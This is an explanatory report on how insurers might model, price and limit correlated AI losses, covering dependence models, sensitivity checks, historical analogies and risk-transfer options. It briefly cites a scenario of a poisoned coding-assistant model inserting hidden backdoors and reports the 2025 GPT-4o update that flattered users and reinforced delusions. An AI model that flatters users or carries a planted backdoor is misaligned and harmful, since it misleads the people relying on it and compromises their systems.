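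The Gaussian copula's weak tail dependence is not an artefact of how it is measured. The classical measures of tail dependence look only at cases where both losses are equally extreme. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, show that these measures can understate the dependence in other copulas but already give the highest possible value for the Gaussian. They see this as another reason to use copulas with more tail dependence.

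A modeller can rarely tell from ordinary data which copula is right. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette found that the Gaussian copula was compatible with most pairs of currencies and major stocks, but they could not rule out a Student's copula, which allows joint extremes, on the same data. They calculate that when the correlation is high, a modeller who chose the Gaussian could miss up to three in five joint extremes. The insurer has only 30 losses to test with, compared with the long price records they used.

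Checking clients in pairs isn't enough either, because an insurer cares most about the largest groups, and independence between pairs does not guarantee independence within larger groups. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) separates the two kinds of independence for this reason.

A more direct approach is to simulate the shared faults themselves. In each simulated year, the program first draws whether each shared component fails, which clients the failure reaches and how much each of them loses. It then draws ordinary losses. Clients' losses coincide because they have the same cause, so the modeller doesn't need to choose a correlation.

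### Which failures AI users share

Simulating shared faults requires a list of them. The most obvious are failures at the three companies that supply the models behind over 80 percent of deployments. If the insurer's clients mirror that market, at least 21 percent of pairs of clients share one of these three providers. Trout and colleagues add the three cloud companies that provide roughly 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on, and the few tools and payment platforms that agents use. For example, researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

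The same fault can affect many users without causing an outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A court ruling that expands liability would also raise losses for many clients at once, even if they used different models.

Trout and colleagues describe two things that limit the damage. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. But a backup protects against an outage better than against a subtle error, because a client has to notice the error before switching.

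Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, explain why failures that hit many users at once are harder to model than hurricanes. A hurricane has an outside trigger and does damage that rises with its measurable intensity, while a faulty model update has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. The faulty update also reaches every client that uses the model. They reviewed 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across many insurers' clients.

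CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, sorts possible AI events into six families. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, defines them by what goes wrong. The last column below is a rough guide to how a simulation might treat each family.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Possible spread |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design creates legal exposure, as when a developer trains it on pirated books | Many clients, if a ruling changes the law |
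| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Usually one client, or many after a faulty update |
| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision itself | Usually one client, or many after a faulty update |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | One site, or every machine with the same software |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI, or trick it | One client for a tailored deepfake, many for a self-spreading worm |
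| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the technology behind the AI fails or disappears | Potentially every user of a model |

The sixth family already has an example. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days, and it returned on July 1 with new guardrails. According to Laux and colleagues, this was the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. A company that had built its services on Fable 5 would have lost access through no fault of its own or of the model.

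For each family, the insurer needs to know which of its clients depend on which component. Laux and colleagues note that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. Based on the scan alone, the simulation would treat a client that uses a model to draft emails the same as one that lets the model approve payments.

Some failures that hit many users at once have no shared component to list. Trout and colleagues are most concerned about agents that interact across companies and amplify one another's errors, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. A simulation could represent them with a Hawkes process, in which each loss makes further losses more likely, but nobody has the data to set its parameters.

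### A book of 10,000 policies

Gen Re, which insures other insurers, uses a hypothetical portfolio to make the effect of a shared failure easy to calculate. An insurer sells 10,000 cyber policies at $15,000 each, which brings in $150 million a year. Each policy pays at most $2 million. In an ordinary year 2 percent of clients have an incident that costs $250,000 on average, so the insurer expects 200 claims and $50 million of losses.

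The simulation can also include an invented event with a 1 percent chance each year, in which a flaw in a shared AI model causes a fifth of the clients to lose their full $2 million. A fifth is roughly the share affected if three equally large providers hold 80 percent of the market, the flaw strikes one of them, and a quarter of its users escape. The event would cost the insurer $4 billion, so it adds 1 percent of that, or $40 million, to the expected loss. This brings the expected loss to $90 million, still well below the premium.

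A modeller who ignored the common cause could give each policy an independent 0.2 percent chance of a full loss, and the expected loss would be the same. The table assumes every ordinary claim costs exactly $250,000.

| | Full losses independent | Full losses from one shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $90 million | $90 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 20 | $106 million | $56 million |
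| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 200 | $116 million | $4.05 billion |

At the 1-in-20 level, the shared event makes the portfolio look safer because most years contain no full losses. At the 1-in-200 level that regulators use, the shared event makes the loss 35 times larger. That loss equals 27 years of premium, or 67 years of the $60 million the insurer expects to keep each year after claims.

A Gaussian copula would still underestimate the chance of many policies having full losses in the same year. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of policies and the same 0.2 percent chance of a full loss for each, at least a fifth of the policies would reach their limits in only about one year in 28,000, instead of one in 100.

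The insurer's own experience would be no better a guide. The chance of ten years without the event is 90 percent, and over those years the insurer would pay out about a third of its premiums and conclude that it was charging more than enough. A short simulation can also miss the event. A run of 100 years has a 37 percent chance of not including it, and the estimated expected loss would then be about $50 million.

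### The missing probability

Gen Re gives no probability for a shared AI failure. In its example, 4,000 of the 10,000 clients use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Gen Re calculates only the insurer's maximum loss, which is 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion. It argues that no insurer's records contain such an event, so any probability a model produced would be based on an assumption.

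The 1 percent annual probability of the invented event is such a number. At 2.5 percent, the expected loss would equal the premium. Ten years without the event would be only 1.16 times as likely at 1 percent as at 2.5 percent, too small a difference to tell the two rates apart.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the costs of AI software sold by subscription, has a similar problem. It describes three events that could affect all of a company's users at once, including a model update that makes every task use more computing and an attack that spreads from tool to tool. It finds no historical losses from which to estimate how strongly users' extreme costs move together, and says the only option is to borrow figures from cloud outages, faulty software updates and attacks on software suppliers.

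A simulation can still include an event whose probability is unknown by treating that probability as an uncertain input in the outer loop. Suppose the insurer thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5 percent. The expected losses are then $54 million, $90 million and $250 million respectively. The average chance is about 2 percent, which gives an overall expected loss of $131 million. At 5 percent the insurer loses money on average, which a single run at 1 percent would not show.

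Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to develop many such scenarios, each with a defined event, a description of how losses spread and an estimate of the largest probable loss. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already done this for cyber catastrophes. These scenarios would improve the simulation's estimates of how many clients a shared fault could reach and how much each would lose. Experts would still have to judge how likely each scenario is.

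## Checking how far the result depends on its assumptions

Estimates of the invented insurer's yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion have ranged from 1 in 97 to 1 in 60,000, depending on which defensible choices went into them. A sensitivity analysis varies those choices to find out which ones affect the estimate.

### Changing the assumptions

The insurer can work through six steps:

1. Write down a baseline, with every choice stated.
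2. Change the prior, the threshold, the severity family and the dependence between losses, one at a time, to values that a competent colleague could defend.
3. Change them in combination.
4. Remove the largest loss and refit.
5. Fit the model to part of the record and predict the rest.
6. Report the range of answers and the choice that moves them most.

The baseline model assumes six independent losses a year, each drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution above $1 million with a shape ξ of 0.8 and a scale of $1 million.

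| Change to the baseline | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 710 |
| Allow for uncertainty in ξ, with no prior | 1 in 170 |
| Allow for it, with a prior centred on 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Raise the threshold to $2 million and get a ξ of 0.45 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Raise the threshold to $2 million and get a ξ of 1.15 | 1 in 99 |
| Use a lognormal distribution | 1 in 60,000 |
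| Remove the largest loss, $20 million | 1 in 2,600 |
| Expect 12 losses a year instead of six | 1 in 355 |
| Add a common-cause event with a 0.5 percent yearly chance | 1 in 160 |

The table has two rows for the threshold because refitting with a $2 million threshold could raise or lower ξ. Only about 14 of the 30 losses exceed $2 million, so the standard error of ξ rises from 0.33 to 0.48, and a change of 0.35 in either direction would not be surprising. The last row counts the event's total cost to the insurer as one loss and assumes it exceeds $1 billion.

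Doubling the frequency only doubles the answer. The largest movements come from changes to the tail, whether through the threshold or the severity family. This ranking can change when two assumptions move together:

| | No common-cause event | Common-cause event added |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.8 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 160 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 200 |

The choice of severity family changes the estimate 85-fold when the model leaves out the event, but hardly matters when the model includes it, because nearly all the risk then comes from an assumed figure of 0.5 percent. An insurer that tested only one change at a time would focus on the severity curve and miss this.

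Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three options for each of five inputs make 243 runs. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes this growth as a garden of forking paths and says analysts should vary the method of computation as well as the model and the data. For the insurer, that means repeating a few runs with more simulated years.

### The prior on the shape

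The record alone gives a ξ of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.33. If both the prior and the evidence from the record follow normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average of their centres, weighted by how precise each one is. For a prior with centre m and standard deviation s:

posterior mean = (m/s² + 0.8/0.33²) / (1/s² + 1/0.33²)

Suppose one modeller thinks AI losses resemble ordinary software failures and centres the prior on 0.5, while another thinks they are closer to cyber losses and centres it on 1.0. Both choose a standard deviation of 0.2.

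| Prior on ξ | Posterior mean | Chance using the posterior mean only | Chance averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Centred on 1.0 | 0.95 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 160 |
| None | 0.80 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 170 |

The third column is calculated with the posterior mean as the true shape, and the two modellers' answers differ by a factor of about 40. The last column averages the chance of a huge loss over every value of the shape ξ that the posterior allows, as the outer loop of a nested simulation does. This raises every answer, because the chance increases much more when ξ is above the mean than it decreases when ξ is below it. With the prior centred on 0.5, shapes above 0.8 have a 10 percent probability but contribute about 60 percent of the risk.

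The averaged answers still differ by a factor of 12. The record isn't enough to tell which modeller is right, because an estimate of 0.8 is only 1.2 times as likely under the prior centred on 1.0 as under the prior centred on 0.5.

Using no prior gives nearly the same answer as the pessimistic prior, because it allows shapes of 1.3 or more, so it isn't a neutral choice. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 is as precise as an estimate from about 80 losses, and the insurer has only 30. A modeller who can't say what evidence supports that precision should use a wider prior.

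### Power-scaling

Refitting a large model for every alternative prior takes time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues developed a faster check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021). It raises the prior to a power, where a power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. With a normal prior, for example, a power of 2 divides the standard deviation by √2. The check does the same to the likelihood, the part of the calculation that comes from the data, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations.

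The method reweights the draws from the original posterior instead of refitting the model, so it is a form of importance sampling. When the prior (or the likelihood) is raised to a power α close to 1, each draw's weight is its prior density (or its likelihood) raised to the power α − 1. The software smooths the largest weights with a generalized Pareto distribution and warns the user when the weights are too uneven to trust.

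The result is a sensitivity score for the prior and another for the data. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest 0.05 as the warning level, which for a normal distribution corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles. The pair of scores helps to diagnose the cause:

- If only the data score is high, the data determine the answer, as most modellers hope.
- If both are high, the prior and the data may disagree.
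- If the prior score is high and the data score is low, the data are too weak to say much.

In their example of weak data, a researcher believes that an event occurs about once in 1,000 cases and then observes 100 cases without one. The insurer's four years without a catastrophe are similarly weak data. With a prior worth one catastrophe in 100 years, doubling the prior's strength halves the estimated rate, while doubling the data lowers it by 4 percent.

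The next table applies the idea to the insurer's ξ, with the prior centred on 0.5. It uses larger changes than the software does, which is possible because normal distributions need no reweighting.

| Change | Posterior mean of ξ | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Prior twice as strong | 0.55 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Prior half as strong | 0.63 | 1 in 900 |
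| Data twice as strong | 0.63 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Data half as strong | 0.55 | 1 in 2,300 |

Changing the prior's strength moves the mean of ξ by less than 0.3 standard deviations, so a check on ξ might not raise a warning, but it changes the chance of a billion-dollar loss fivefold. The insurer should run the check on the probability it intends to use as well as on the parameters. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise advise users of complex models to focus on the quantities they care about.

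The check can reveal a prior that is stronger than its author intended. In one example, a model predicts body fat from 13 body measurements, with the same prior for the effect of each. The check gave a warning for wrist size. The prior looked vague, but it was pulling the wrist effect towards zero because wrists vary much less than waists. With priors scaled to each measurement, the estimated effect changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

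Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. If the prior expresses real knowledge, a warning may be a reason to re-examine the model or report the disagreement. The method can also miss problems, because it makes a prior stronger or weaker but can't just move its centre, and it has no effect on a flat prior. An insurer that used a flat prior on ξ would get no warning, even though its answer of 1 in 170 depends on that choice.

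The same technique works for clustered losses. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) applied it to a Hawkes process model of aggressive episodes in young psychiatric patients with autism. When the researchers modelled each patient separately, the results for patients with few or no recorded episodes were highly sensitive to the prior. An insurer estimating how many further losses each AI failure triggers would have the same difficulty.

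Kallioinen and colleagues distribute their method as an R package, priorsense, which needs a fitted model. *bayprior* (2026) describes a package that checks for conflict between simple priors and the data before any fitting, so a modeller could use it first and priorsense afterwards.

### Removing and predicting losses

Refitting the model without the largest loss shows how much the result depends on one event. If the insurer's largest loss is $20 million, removing it lowers ξ from 0.8 to about 0.68 and divides the estimated probability of a billion-dollar loss by almost four. The refit isn't a better estimate, because the loss happened, but it shows that the next claim can raise the estimate by a similar amount.

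Predicting held-out losses is a better test in principle, because a model that fits the past too closely will predict badly. The insurer could fit the model to the first four years of losses and calculate how probable each loss in the fifth year was under the model. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, since a random split hides changes over time.

With heavy tails, the test needs far more data than the insurer has. Suppose the true ξ is 0.8 and the rival model uses 0.5, with the same scale. On average, each held-out loss is only 1.03 times as probable under the true model as under the rival. Six losses would favour the true model by about 1.2 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 100 losses, or 17 years of data. Refitting the scale for each model would make the difference even smaller.

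A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If the model predicts six losses above $1 million in a year and 20 occur, something is wrong with the model. An accurate prediction shows only that the model describes losses of a few million dollars.

### When the model itself is wrong

All these checks compare models that the insurer has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine the possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is wrong. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives its probability on the assumption that the report is right. The probability that a reader needs is

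P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million, has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The second term is 1 percent of 1 in 1,000, or ten in a million. The total is therefore 11 in a million, 11 times the model's own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

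The correction matters only for very small estimates. With the same chance that the model is wrong and the same risk if it is, an estimate of 1 in 170 would barely change. Uncertainty about the model could also lower a probability, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

A 1 percent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They separate three sources of error:

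- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

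For the insurer, the theory would be that losses come from a stable process, and the model would be the generalized Pareto distribution with a Poisson count. A calculation error might be recording a loss in thousands of dollars instead of millions.

The obvious objection is that the risk if the model is wrong is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For a one-in-a-million estimate with a 1 percent chance of error, it determines the result:

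| Risk if the model is wrong | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 920,000 |

The formula is more useful for testing a claim of safety than for producing a new number. Ord and colleagues apply it this way to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They argue that nobody should assume such a low figure without a reason. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in any argument for that figure is far larger.

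The insurer can replace part of the guess with a calculation. If its lognormal and generalized Pareto models are equally likely to be right, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is about 1 in 1,400. The insurer then has to guess only about models that nobody has listed, though these may matter most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. It finds that they priced the dangers they had recognised reasonably well but did badly on the others. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

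Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, having one team look for danger while another makes the main estimate, and using independent arguments. If two independent models each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the first example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But two models that an insurer fits to the same 30 losses aren't independent, because if those losses are misleading, both models will be wrong.

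### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power gives a rare chance to compare small estimated probabilities with later events. In the 1960s, US regulators commissioned an estimate, which put the chance of a major reactor accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation. The American Nuclear Society recounts that a second method, which mixed judgment with failure data, gave a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year, and that the regulators' staff found the estimates useless. In 1975, the official Rasmussen Report put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

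A 1981 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backwards from insurers' premiums. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400, or 50 times the official figure. The same review concludes from a 1992 NRC study of near misses that the insurers were closer to the truth, but the evidence is more mixed.

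| Evidence | Rate per reactor-year | Insurers' 1 in 400 | Official 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses and one accident at US reactors, 1969–79 | 1 in 220 to 1 in 590 | Within the range | 34 to 90 times too low |
| Five reactors in about 22,500 reactor-years worldwide | 1 in 4,500 | 11 times too high | 4 times too low |
| A wider definition of core damage | 1 in 1,400 | 3.5 times too high | 14 times too low |

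The first row comes from a study that NRC (1982) described as a progress report. According to NRC (1983), an industry institute disputed the study's estimate, saying it was 30 times too high. But the institute counted reactor-years up to 1982 without the near misses from the last three of those years, which would make its rate too low.

The five reactors in the second row are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This count and the wider definition come from *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. The newer total of reactor-years comes from Devanney's *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap*. The insurers' rate implies about 56 accidents, and the official rate implies about one. If Fukushima counts as one event, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, there have been three accidents, and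 the official rate would produce three or more about 10 percent of the time.

The insurers' figure was therefore closer for American reactors of the 1970s, and the official figure was somewhat closer for the worldwide record on the narrow definition. This is partly because reactors changed. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor after the 1970s. Premiums also include a charge for profit and caution, so the probability they imply should be too high.

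Official estimates of the probability of the most expensive accidents were much less accurate. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) quotes a 1975 estimate that the chance of damage above $8 billion was about one in 100 million a year. Even if that figure is per reactor, the chance of such a loss in all the reactor-years so far would be only about 1 in 4,400. Fukushima cost far more than $8 billion. In the records of Wheatley and colleagues, it accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents since 1946.

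They also checked how much alpha depends on the threshold. For accidents after 1980, it stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion. The median accident cost about 3.5 times less than before 1980, but the tail was heavier.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticizes the official studies for leaving out causes of accidents by assuming that plants had no design faults and that reactor vessels could not fail. The studies were still useful. The 1975 report found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and four years later Three Mile Island failed largely because of a small leak and operator errors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that this kind of analysis helped to improve safety, but that regulators should not use its risk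 estimates as the sole or primary basis for decisions. The insurers also rate individual plants after inspecting them, and their ratings correlate with the NRC's own reports. The insurers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones even though their overall rate was uncertain.

### Banks' internal models

From 2006, the Basel Committee let banks use their own models of loss frequency and severity to set capital for failed processes and systems. In March 2016 it proposed withdrawing this option. The committee's reasons, as quoted by Finadium (2016), were that the models were complex and that banks modelled in so many different ways that their results were hard to compare. It thought this made capital requirements vary too much between banks. Its secretary general, Bill Coen, had already told Risk.net, in *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, that the approach "has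 not worked as intended".

The complaint was that banks with similar risks could reach very different capital figures, not that the models had predicted losses badly. Nobody could have checked the predictions, since the capital was meant to cover losses expected once in 1,000 years. Moscadelli had earlier estimated infinite mean losses, while Dutta and Perry estimated finite ones, which shows how easily banks' figures could differ without anyone acting in bad faith. A bank could also prefer the model that required less capital.

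The replacement is a standard formula that, according to JD Supra, uses only a bank's financial statements and record of past losses, with no modelling. Some regulators have dropped even the loss record. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that the UK will ignore past losses when its rules start in January 2027, partly because the formula raises capital more and more slowly as losses grow. Two British banks of the same size and business will then need the same capital even if one has lost far more.

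Banks kept the models and, according to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, planned to reuse them for Pillar 2, the part of the rules in which a bank and its supervisor assess risks that the standard formula misses. Banks also built up large records of their losses during the modelling years, including the 47,000 losses that Moscadelli analysed. AI insurers do not yet have such records.

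## Using a fragile estimate to set prices, limits and thresholds

Bank regulators could replace internal models with a standard formula. AI insurers have no such formula, but they can choose which part of the risk they need to estimate. To sell cover, the invented insurer needs to estimate only the part of each loss that it agrees to pay.

### A $10 million limit

Suppose the insurer pays the first $10 million of any loss and the client bears the rest. The table splits the mean loss between them, in millions of dollars, for the three shapes used before, with the threshold and scale both set to $1 million.

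| Part of the loss | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million, which the insurer pays | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| From $10 million to $1 billion | 0.36 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Above $1 billion | 0.004 | 0.94 | infinite |
| Whole loss | 3.0 | 6.0 | infinite |

The estimated mean loss ranges from $3 million to infinity, but if the policy limits the payout, the mean payout varies by only about 30 percent. At six losses a year, the insurer expects to pay between $16 million and $21 million annually, and it could afford to base its price on the top of that range.

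Frequency then matters more than shape. If losses grow with AI use and there are 31 next year instead of six, the expected payout at a ξ of 0.8 rises from $18 million to $94 million. Shape matters more at a higher limit. With a limit of $50 million, the mean payout per loss is $2.9 million if ξ is 0.5 and $5.4 million if it is 1.1.

Losses above the limit, which nobody can estimate well, stay with the client, who can seldom pass them on to the company that supplied the model. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but they protect customers against intellectual property claims. If a client pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $50 million through the model's errors, the provider owes at most $200,000, the insurer pays $10 million, and the client bears almost $40 million. If the client goes bankrupt, its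 customers or the public bear what it can't pay.

### Limits, exclusions and silent cover

Insurers are already limiting their exposure in this way. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

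Other insurers are excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, and the other two remove parts of that cover. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, but insurers don't always use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

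An exclusion may not eliminate the insurer's exposure. W.R. Berkley's wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that a definition broad enough to include predictive text can be challenged as ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

Most AI exposure is still in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90 percent for AI agents. The Hindustan Times attributes a similar figure to the broker Aon, but three Aon staff co-wrote the Trout report, so the two figures are not independent. An insurer with silent cover carries a risk it has not priced or counted. The invented insurer's $10 million limit would not cap its losses if the same client could also claim under an older cyber policy.

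### Who could carry the rest

Several proposals would move the largest losses away from individual companies. One is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues suggest one for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, modelled on the mutual that insures American nuclear plants. Afroze's model is the clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. If the mean loss is infinite, sharing losses doesn't make members safer, so the main benefit of a mutual of a few AI developers would have to come from supervising its members.

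Catastrophe bonds would move the risk to investors, who lose their money if a defined disaster happens and otherwise earn high interest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money a year. It adds four to six times that amount to compensate them for the uncertainty, for a total yearly payment of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

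The 2 percent expected loss is an assumption, but at a payment of 12 percent, investors would still break even if it were six times as high, before counting interest on the money they put up. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, this would be evidence that the risk is high. But investors might also stay away because an AI disaster would lower the value of their other investments, or because they know much less than the developers, which Trout and colleagues see as a limit on how much bond prices can reveal.

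Only governments could cover the largest losses. For American nuclear plants, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that damage from its systems could exceed what the entire insurance industry could pay, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

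A government backstop shifts the largest losses to taxpayers, but it doesn't make those losses easier to estimate, because taxpayers have no better data than the insurers. The government can require premiums or safety requirements in return. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has made a modest profit for the government, while the American terrorism scheme is simply a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness.

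### Are the warnings overblown?

In July 2026, the Financial Times covered Trout and colleagues' report, including its scenario of an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. According to PYMNTS, some unnamed industry figures called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the report's lead author, replied that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has "quantified and managed" the risk. Rosanes describes the $100 billion as a scenario, not a forecast, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

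Sceptics can point to the low claims so far. The large cases that Allianz Commercial is following might cost the industry about $100 million, a thousandth of the loss in the scenario. According to Digi24, Jaymin Kim of the broker Marsh argues that AI is a new way of causing familiar harms rather than a separate kind of risk. Marsh has a commercial interest in this view because it represents companies that buy insurance, and it has written to leading insurers to oppose AI exclusions.

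Investors filed 22 securities class actions over AI in the United States between January and August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023, IT-Online reports. This is good evidence that ordinary claims will rise, but we can learn little from it about a $100 billion event.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A few years of low claims can't rule out a rare catastrophe, but justifying a price for that risk requires a probability, which neither Trout and colleagues nor the critics in these reports give. If the yearly chance of the $100 billion event were 1 in 1,000, its expected cost would be $100 million a year, about the same as all the large cases Allianz is following. At 1 in 100, it would be $1 billion a year.

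### Belief and plausibility

One response is to stop asking for a single probability. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, that probability describes randomness better than ignorance, and that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three answers to questions about rolling a star are reasonable:

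- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- The probability is 1/3, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

For AI risk, Lohn would ask each expert how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C) and how certain they are that it won't (N). The remainder, 1 − C − N, is ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C/(C + N).

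This can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both could have the same 0.05 percent belief that a catastrophe will happen, with the sceptics 49.95 percent certain that none will and the concerned group 0.15 percent certain. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for these separate figures, so this is only a possibility.

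Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 percent, and on the rule for handling conflict between them.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
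| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule treats it as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice judging belief than probability.

Lohn lists four other tools without explaining them. The table compares all five.

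| Tool | What it asks for | How it represents ignorance | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and plausibility | Evidence for and against an event | The gap between the two | Whether to act now or look for more evidence |
| Probability box | The lowest and highest credible probability of each size of loss | The space between the two curves | Whether a choice is right at both ends |
| Possibility theory | A score from 0 to 1 for how possible each outcome is | Many outcomes can score 1 together | Which outcomes to rule out |
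| Fuzzy sets | How well a case fits a vague label, such as "severe" | Partial membership, which describes vagueness more than ignorance | How to sort risks into categories |
| Convex model | Bounds on the uncertain inputs | No value within the bounds counts as likelier than another | How to prepare for the worst case within them |

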